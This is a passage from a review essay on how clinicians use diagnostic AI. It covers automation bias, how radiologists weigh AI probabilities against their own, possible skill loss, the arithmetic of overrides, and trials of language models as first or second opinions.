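Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, while another 28% were right both times. With only two pieces of wrong advice per radiologist, the experiment can hardly show whether some are more gullible than others. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each piece, 25% would be wrong both times and 25% right both times by luck alone.

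Interviews give a more confident picture than the experiments do. The 13 obstetricians and midwives in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* wanted to know a system's sensitivity and specificity, how many recordings its developers had used, and which patients it didn't work for. They expected to judge its reliability themselves. One obstetrician said you couldn't go to court and say "the computer told me it's okay". But none of them used the system in the study, and the paper leaves open whether they would keep this attitude once they had it on the ward. Gaube's experiment with radiologists shows how far people's opinions of AI advice can differ from what they do with it.

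### Language models and missing prompts

Newer experiments suggest that knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't fully protect clinicians from its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in how AI works. Half received ordinary suggestions from a language model. The others received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

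A model can also mislead by failing to flag something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS readers as they assessed 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

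Readers may have taken the missing prompt as a sign that the mammogram was clear. The eye tracking suggests that they kept looking, since their gaze settled 0.44 times per second, down only slightly from 0.47. That decrease was small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so the AI may have affected how readers judged what they saw more than whether they saw it.

When the AI wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, readers unexpectedly made fewer false recalls with it than without it, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, with three prompts scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked it for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. A low score next to a doubtful spot may have reassured them.

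These groups of readers were small, and the AI was wrong on nearly half of the mammograms. In a more typical test described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate with AI support and spent more time looking at the lesions. In both experiments the AI influenced where readers looked, and whether this helped depended on where it directed them.

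### How radiologists weigh a probability against their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how far people move towards an AI's answer, whereas most of these experiments measure whether people accept or reject it. They hired 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same X-ray with and without AI at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare each change in their estimates with the change that probability theory implies.

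The AI was more accurate than nearly two thirds of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. But on average, AI assistance did not improve their diagnoses. It helped when the predicted probability was close to 0 or 1, and made their diagnoses worse when the prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which was not given to the AI, did improve their diagnoses.

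Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent evidence, even though both drew on the same image.

These mistakes can partly offset each other. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Taken alone, the AI's result is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. But she has already noticed most of the same signs, so the result should only double her odds, giving 33%. If she treats it as entirely new evidence, she multiplies her odds by six and reaches 60%. If she also gives it half the proper weight, she multiplies them by the square root of six, or about 2.4, and reaches 38%.

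Here the two mistakes nearly cancel out, but in other cases they don't. If the AI's result reflects nothing that she missed, she should stay at 20% but still moves to 38%. If most of the evidence behind it is new to her, the result might justify multiplying her odds by five, which gives 56%, but she stops at 38%. To use the AI well, she has to know how much its evidence overlaps with hers, and she can't learn that from a probability alone.

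Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, but counting the same evidence twice can make its help harmful. A later version of the research, with 227 radiologists, also found that they underweighted the AI.

Other doctors discard good advice too. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested AI advice on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of all cases. Of their changes of mind, 9% were from a correct answer to an incorrect one even though the AI's advice was correct. That advice can't have persuaded them of the wrong answer, so some changes seen after AI advice probably happen because examiners reconsider on their own.

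### What happens over years of use

Experiments last hours, but clinicians may learn when to trust a model if they use it for longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large US health system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and marked the suspicious area.

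Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could be due to learning or automation bias.

The fall in rejections doesn't show whether the radiologists' trust in the AI became more appropriate or excessive. If about 12% of the flags were false, they had moved towards the right level of trust, but if about 30% were false, they had started at the right level and become too trusting. Even the right level would help only if they were rejecting the false flags.

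Repeat scans provide only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of those repeat scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a repeat scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical.

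Even after five years, some of the radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive flags and others almost none. Those who hovered their cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags, while those who hovered much less or much more agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered much less were bypassing the AI and those who hovered much more were checking it closely. If so, a hospital that tracked only override rates could miss that two radiologists with the same rate were using the AI in very different ways.

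### Whether a better model gets more trust

If clinicians could tell how good a model was, they would follow a better one more often. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*. Thirty readers looked for lung cancer on 120 chest X-rays without AI. The researchers then divided them into two equally skilled groups, and each group read the X-rays again with a different model. One model was trained on the full dataset and the other on a tenth of it. The readers didn't know there were two models.

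RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) reports that, on X-rays of intermediate difficulty, the stronger of two AI models was right 85% of the time and the weaker one 45%. Readers changed their original reading to follow the stronger model in 67% of cases and the weaker one in 59%. They trusted the stronger model more, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in accuracy. The stronger model raised readers' area under the curve from 0.77 to 0.82, while the weaker one left it at 0.75. One author worked for Lunit, a company that sells this kind of software.

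This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the accuracy gap. None compared models ranging from as accurate as their users to far more accurate while telling users the size of the gap, and none did so for forecasts that clinicians can't check. Views about how clinicians would treat a true authority are therefore extrapolated from models that were roughly their equals or that researchers had deliberately impaired.

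*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. If this holds for forecasts, clinicians will rely on a model most when they are least able to catch its mistakes. That would be reasonable if the model's forecasts had a good record, but dangerous with a model like the Epic Sepsis Model, whose record is poor.

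### Seniority

More experienced clinicians are generally less likely to follow bad advice. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, also found much less automation bias among those with more training. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

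But experienced clinicians may resist good advice as well. In the Barrett's study, they were more likely than novices to change to an incorrect answer, and they stayed more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. They also have less to gain. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that AI help made 41 clinicians more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions, with improvements of 17% among the least competent, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most competent.

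The same AI can therefore be a near-peer to a consultant and closer to an authority for a trainee. A trainee who follows the AI more than her consultant does may be making good use of it. But job titles are a rough guide at best. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between experience and agreement with the AI in practice, and in Lee's experiment the readers' characteristics did not predict their accuracy with AI.

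### Who gives an opinion first

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, the clinician makes her diagnosis before she sees the model's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's answers immediately. The other had to record provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

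Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not take them more time. Answering first preserved their independence but also seems to have made them attached to their initial answers, so disagreeing with the AI may not prompt a second look.

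The effect may be weaker for language models that diagnose whole cases. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then saw an AI agent's suggestions. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, though they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources.

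Whether a clinician should make a diagnosis before or after seeing the model's answer probably depends on how much more accurate the model is. If the two are about equally accurate, diagnosing first is valuable because an independent answer may help the clinician catch the model's mistakes. If the model is far more accurate, there are few mistakes to catch, and a clinician who sticks to her first answer will reject the model's correct diagnoses more often than its wrong ones.

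With language models, the clinician can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models on cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and found that giving a model a clinician's suspected diagnoses or planned tests before it answered could make its later recommendations better or worse. If a clinician types "I think this is pneumonia" and the model gives the same diagnosis, that is weak evidence that she is right. She can avoid this problem by recording her diagnosis separately and giving the model only the facts of the case.

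### Explanations, scores and similar cases

Explanations may not help clinicians spot a model's mistakes, though developers often hope they will. In Jabbour's experiment, biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and about 9 points with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, a difference that could easily be chance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that adding an explanation did not significantly change how closely doctors followed the AI's suggestion. It also cites a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

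Language models can generate explanations in ordinary prose, which might work better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

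| Advice | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (top choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That explanation fits the comparison with the ranked list, which seems to have led radiologists to believe the answer must be on it. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, so the explanation doesn't fit that comparison.

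The step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice, though GPT-4 was also correct more often when it reasoned this way. The format still had an advantage after adjusting statistically for the model's correctness, but it had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. A persuasive explanation is useful if the model is usually right, even if it doesn't help anyone catch mistakes.

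Solomon and colleagues showed physicians the AI's diagnosis alongside four X-rays from other patients in whom doctors had confirmed that diagnosis. The physicians could compare these with their own patient's X-ray. When the AI was right, these physicians were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who could view a heat map and 64% for those who saw only the diagnosis. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, all three groups were right about a quarter of the time.

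Perhaps this is because the retrieved X-rays illustrated only the diagnosis that the AI had suggested. A physician might notice more mistakes if she also saw examples of the main alternatives. In Tschandl's experiments with skin lesions, however, clinicians benefited more from seeing the AI's probability for each diagnosis than from seeing similar images.

According to RSNA, Dratsch also recommends showing probabilities, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities would let clinicians tell a marginal flag from a strong one, which the London arbitrators couldn't do. But the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment misused the probabilities they were given, and seeing uncertain predictions from the AI made their diagnoses worse. A hospital could hide results near the middle of the scale, but clinicians would soon learn that a missing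 result means the AI is unsure.

Clinicians' own confidence may also help identify wrong diagnoses. Gaube's participants felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, even when they had followed the advice. Software could ask clinicians how confident they are and suggest a colleague's opinion when their confidence is low.

### How clinicians could lose their skill

Clinicians can check a model's work only while they can still do that work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

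The rate may have fallen because the endoscopists had come to depend on the AI to spot polyps. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since the study was not randomised. After the AI was introduced, the rate in procedures that used it was about 25%, still lower than the endoscopists' earlier rate without AI. Unless the AI was useless or the loss of skill was very large, this suggests that at least some of the fall came from a change in the patients.

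Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other direct evidence of skill loss from diagnostic AI. Nobody has yet shown whether the fall lasts, reverses when clinicians practise without AI, or happens in other specialties.

If the effect is real, it could make a symmetric relationship asymmetric even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a clinician and a model are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Her overrides help if she overrides more often when she alone is right than when the model alone is right. If her accuracy slips to 75%, she has to be about 1.9 times as likely to override when she alone is right as when the model alone is right for her overrides to help. An access gap may also open, because a clinician who no longer recognises a flat polyp can't tell whether the box drawn by the AI contains one.

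The change could also reinforce itself. A new comparison would show the model outperforming clinicians by 10 points, which would seem to justify deferring to it more, and clinicians would then get even less practice. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. The danger is greatest for work that clinicians already do well, such as reading mammograms or finding polyps. Ophthalmologists have much less to lose from a model that forecasts wet macular degeneration, because they seldom made such forecasts before.

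Sánchez suggests that hospitals consider auditing how well clinicians perform without AI. Doing this in ordinary practice would be slow and would mean withholding AI from patients who might benefit. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before and another 800 after, so a hospital could monitor its endoscopists as a group but not individually. Testing clinicians on recorded procedures and old scans with known outcomes would be quicker, and the test could include many more polyps or cancers than a clinician sees in an ordinary week.

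## Whether a clinician improves on a more accurate model

A hospital with an accurate model has to decide whether to give a clinician the final say. Doing so could make its diagnoses better or worse, depending on how often she is right when the model is wrong and whether she can recognise those cases.

The arithmetic assumes that a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone examines the patient, and that a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. It also assumes that each reader is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients, and that readers make their errors independently.

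### How much weight each reader should get

If a reader who is right with probability *p* says a patient has the disease, the odds that the patient has it are *p* to 1 − *p*, or 4 to 1 for a reader who is right 80% of the time. When two independent readers agree, their odds multiply, as in the rule Easwaran and colleagues propose.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best way to combine the readers is a weighted vote in which each reader's weight is

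log[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

| Reader's accuracy | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Two independent readers who are each right 80% of the time are both right in 64 cases out of 100 and disagree in 32. Each is right in half of the disagreements, so someone who knows only their overall accuracy can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves the pair at 80%. A third independent reader with the same accuracy would settle about 26 of the 32 disagreements correctly, so a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Arbitration in breast screening works on the same principle, although arbitrators who see the earlier opinions are not fully independent.

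A 90% accurate model has exactly twice the weight of a 75% accurate clinician. Two such clinicians who independently disagree with the model tie with it, and three outvote it. If a hospital knows only that a clinician is right 75% of the time, it should never let her opinion alone overrule the model.

The weights stay the same when a disease is rare, but the vote has to start from the disease's actual odds, as in Easwaran's formula.

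### A 90% model and a 75% clinician

With independent errors, 100 cases divide up as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Clinician wrong | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The clinician and the model disagree in 30 cases, and the model is right in 22.5 of those. A clinician who always follows the model is 90% accurate. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls to 82.5%. A study that compared this only with her unaided accuracy of 75% would find that the model had helped her, but more patients would have been diagnosed correctly if she had always followed the model.

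She can do better if she knows when she is likely to be right. Suppose she feels sure in 40 of the 100 cases and is right in 95% of them. Her overall accuracy is still 75%, so she is right in about 62% of the other 60.

| Cases | Clinician's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Whom to follow | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 she is sure about | 95% | 90% | Clinician | 38 |
| 60 others | 62% | 90% | Model | 54 |

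This gives 92%, better than either alone. Her weight is higher than the model's 2.20 when she is sure (2.94) and lower when she isn't (0.48).

To get this result, she has to defer to the model in about 24 of their 30 disagreements. She is sure of her answer in fewer than 6, and she is right in about 4 of those. The two-point gain also depends on her confidence being justified. If she were right in only 85% of the cases she felt sure about, following her in those cases would lower overall accuracy to 88%, and the hospital would do better to use the model alone.

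### Shared errors and private information

The same cases are often hard for both clinicians and models. The more errors they share, the less a clinician can add to a more accurate model, however well she judges when to override it. In the table, the clinician's accuracy stays at 75% and the model's at 90%, while the number of errors they share varies.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Cases only the clinician gets right | Accuracy if someone always picks the right answer |
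|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.5 (independent errors) | 30 | 7.5 | 97.5% |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 93% |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 90% |

In the last row, the clinician makes all of the model's mistakes and 15 of her own, so every one of her overrides would be a mistake. She disagrees with the model half as often as when their errors are independent, which might be mistaken for a sign that they work well together.

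Shared difficulty can also lower the 92% result. A clinician tends to feel sure about easy cases, and the model may also be more accurate on them. Suppose the model is right in 97% of the 40 cases she is sure about and in about 85% of the rest, which still makes 90% overall. Following her in the 40 cases now reduces the total to about 89%, even though she is right in 95% of them. Following her improves the total only if she is more accurate than the model on those cases.

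Second opinions also lose value when people share errors. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, studied medical novices who looked for lung cancer on CT scans. They simulated committees of three in which the third member gave an opinion only if the first two disagreed. The committees were more accurate than their members, but less accurate than they would have been if the members' errors were independent. On the researchers' measure, this shortfall was 0.06 for novices who never had AI and 0.02 for those who had it while reading the scans.

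These novices' mistakes became less alike even though they used the same AI. Having AI only during training made novices' mistakes more alike, raising the shortfall to 0.07. The committees consisted entirely of people, so we can't tell from their results how many mistakes the novices shared with the AI.

A clinician's most promising way to improve on the model is to use private information, meaning facts that the model lacks. Suppose that 5 patients in 100 have an important fact missing from their records, like the swollen calf of the woman who was short of breath. The model diagnoses half of these patients correctly, and a clinician who notices the fact diagnoses 90% correctly. If she overrides the model only for them, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. This is the same gain as before, but she has to be the better judge for only 5 patients instead of 40.

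A clinician also has to judge how much of her evidence the model already has, which Agarwal's radiologists did badly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) calls this correlation awareness and treats it as separate from trust in the AI.

### A test for overrides

Complementarity means that a clinician and a model are more accurate together than either is alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a condition for it that doesn't require independent errors. Suppose the model is more accurate than the clinician, and she never changes an answer on which they agree. They then achieve complementarity if and only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In the worked example, a clinician who overrode the model only when she felt sure was correct in about 68% of her overrides, while one who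 overrode it at random was correct in 25%.

Campagner and colleagues looked at seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column below is calculated from the counts they published.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
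| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding, from endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Only the last three achieved complementarity, and in all three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and most of the clinicians' overrides were wrong.

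Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people rely so heavily on a strong AI that they stop correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies kept their original answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, which suggests that overreliance isn't the explanation.

Clinicians who failed to beat their AI were not always worse at recognising its mistakes than those who succeeded. In the study of heart tracings, clinicians kept their answer 86% of the time when only they were right and 59% of the time when only the AI was right. In the colitis study, the figures were 78% and 66%. The heart-tracing group was therefore more selective, but only the colitis group beat its AI. The heart-tracing AI was 11 points more accurate than its users, while the colitis AI was 3 points less accurate. A clinician has to be far more selective to beat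 a much more accurate model than to beat one of similar accuracy, and the heart-tracing group was only a little more selective.

Seven studies are too few to establish a pattern. Five used a simulated AI, and the spinal study, which had the largest gain, used only 12 images.

### What the reviews found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 370 results from 106 experiments, across many fields, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

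| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. Emanuel and colleagues rely on the last row to argue for autonomous AI in medicine.

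One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

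Both tasks left room for improvement. If errors were independent, the person, the AI or both were right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People achieved most of the possible improvement with the birds and none of it with the reviews. But part of this difference is arithmetic, because someone who is right 55% of the time has far less reason to overrule an AI than someone who is right 81% of the time.

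The last row of the table is an average across systems, more than 95% of which had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily have been chance. Comparing each pair with whichever did better alone is also slightly biased against the pair, because some of the better one's lead may be luck.

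*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same literature and attributes the discouraging result to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. That explanation is plausible when participants use an AI for an hour and never learn which answers were right. It is more encouraging for radiologists, who can find out what a biopsy showed, than for clinicians who use forecasts and may never learn whether overriding one was a mistake.

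Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Results were better in studies that divided the work between people and AI, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

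Most of these experiments were not about medicine, but a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI reached a similar conclusion. Medical Economics quotes its finding that physician-AI teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor did better than whichever of the physician or the AI was stronger. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, adds that AI generally helped the clinicians, and that teams did better when clinicians considered its output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

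### Trials with language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use conventional digital resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true effect could plausibly range from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

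GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI (confidence interval 2 to 30 points). The physicians with AI therefore had access to much better answers but gained almost nothing from them. Goh and colleagues suggest that these physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them. As Sánchez notes, the trial tested none of these explanations.

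GPT-4 was more useful in a similar trial on managing patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians who used the model scored 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the diagnostic vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a collaborator. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis, and the clinician could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer. The seventy clinicians were in two groups, which differed in whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first.

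| Who worked on the case | Score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians, with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians, with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

The AI's 90% is not quite comparable with the other scores, because it matches the AI's median of 89.5%, while the clinicians' scores are averages. The AI's average in the results section is 87%, only 2 points above the average for clinicians who saw its opinion first. The difference between the AI and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, but the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers, so the trial can't show that the two performed equally well.

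The trial shows that clinicians can benefit much more from a language model than they did in Goh's trial. It doesn't establish that they improve on the model's answers, since a clinician who copied them all would score as well as the AI. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, because clinicians without AI and AI without clinicians both scored about the same as in the earlier trial. That is a reasonable inference, but their clinicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

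When clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The clinician's answers also appeared to influence the AI when it gave the second opinion, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. A workflow meant to combine two opinions can therefore produce shared errors, which make a second opinion less useful.

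Other studies suggest that clinicians and language models could complement each other but often don't. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with AI did worse than the best language models alone. The physicians left many of the AI's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case.

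A plan for a patient can combine a clinician's and a model's ideas, whereas a yes-or-no diagnosis requires a choice between them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly argues that when a question has many possible answers, a clinician and a model may together reach a diagnosis that neither had proposed. The arithmetic for two readers does not account for this possibility.

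A hospital can also combine the clinician's diagnoses with the AI's, without asking the clinician to judge the AI's. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. Medical students' diagnoses, combined with those of one or more models, also outperformed those of groups of clinicians. Combining diagnoses may be a better way to use a clinician's knowledge if that knowledge is useful but her overrides are not.

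### What vignettes cannot show

A vignette gives the clinician and the AI the same preselected facts, so it removes most of the private information that could help her improve on a more accurate model. She can't notice that a patient is out of breath after crossing the room or ask his wife when the confusion began. In Agarwal's experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw a clinical history that the AI lacked. Goh's and Everett's vignette trials could not detect that advantage.

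Vignettes can also make the AI look better than it would in practice. Everett and colleagues point out that language models learn from text that often includes structured cases, so the format may suit them. Neither the clinician nor the AI has to take a history, examine the patient or choose the tests that produced the facts. The AI also doesn't have to deal with errors in the record, such as the urine reading from a kinked catheter.

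But physicians might not beat the AI in a real clinic, where they would have less time, more interruptions and perhaps an incomplete history of their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians conducted a consultation rather than reading a finished case. Physicians with AI were not significantly more or less accurate than the AI alone, and the estimate was too uncertain to show whether they added anything.

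Each case in Everett's trial was worth 19 points. Only 2 were for the final diagnosis, and others were for plausible alternatives and evidence on both sides, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were correct. The trial also used only six vignettes, so a model that happened to do badly on one would score noticeably lower.

A vignette also cannot show whether a better answer would have helped a patient, because a clinician who scores 10 points higher on it may still order the same scan and prescribe the same drug. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from combining people with AI but usually measured performance on a short task.

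### Dividing cases by confidence

Since clinicians find it hard to choose which answers to override, a hospital could use the model's confidence to assign each case to whichever reader is likely to be more accurate on it. If that confidence is well calibrated, the model is right in about 60% of the cases where it is 60% confident, so a clinician who is 75% accurate should decide those cases. When the model is 99% confident, the hospital should use its answer instead of hers.

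Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, tested such schemes on 414 chest X-rays. Nine physicians had rated the X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure that doctors often miss, from 1 (confident the signs were absent) to 8 (confident they were present). The researchers converted the AI's probabilities to the same scale and treated a 4 or 5 from either the physician or the AI as unsure. They judged each physician, and the AI, against the majority view of the other physicians.

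| Arrangement | Accuracy | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0 |
| Physician decides, AI takes over when she is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| AI decides, physician takes over when it is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | 100 |
| Physician reads first, another decides if the AI disagrees | 87.1% | 123 |

Letting the AI decide first worked because when its confidence was low, a physician was more likely to be right. On the fifth of X-rays where this happened, the physicians were right 70% of the time and the AI 60%. The physicians were less aware of their own limits. They were unsure about only 6% of X-rays, so there were few cases where the AI could help them.

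The last row is almost exactly Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. The rule improved on the AI alone even though the physicians were less accurate than the AI, which supports calling in a colleague. But it needed about six times as many physician readings as letting the AI go first, for nearly the same accuracy.

The gain over the AI alone was about 2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also simulated the schemes with readings that physicians had already made, but a physician who received only the X-rays that were too hard for the AI might read them more carefully, or might become exhausted. Because other physicians supplied the correct answers, the test could not detect mistakes that most of them shared.

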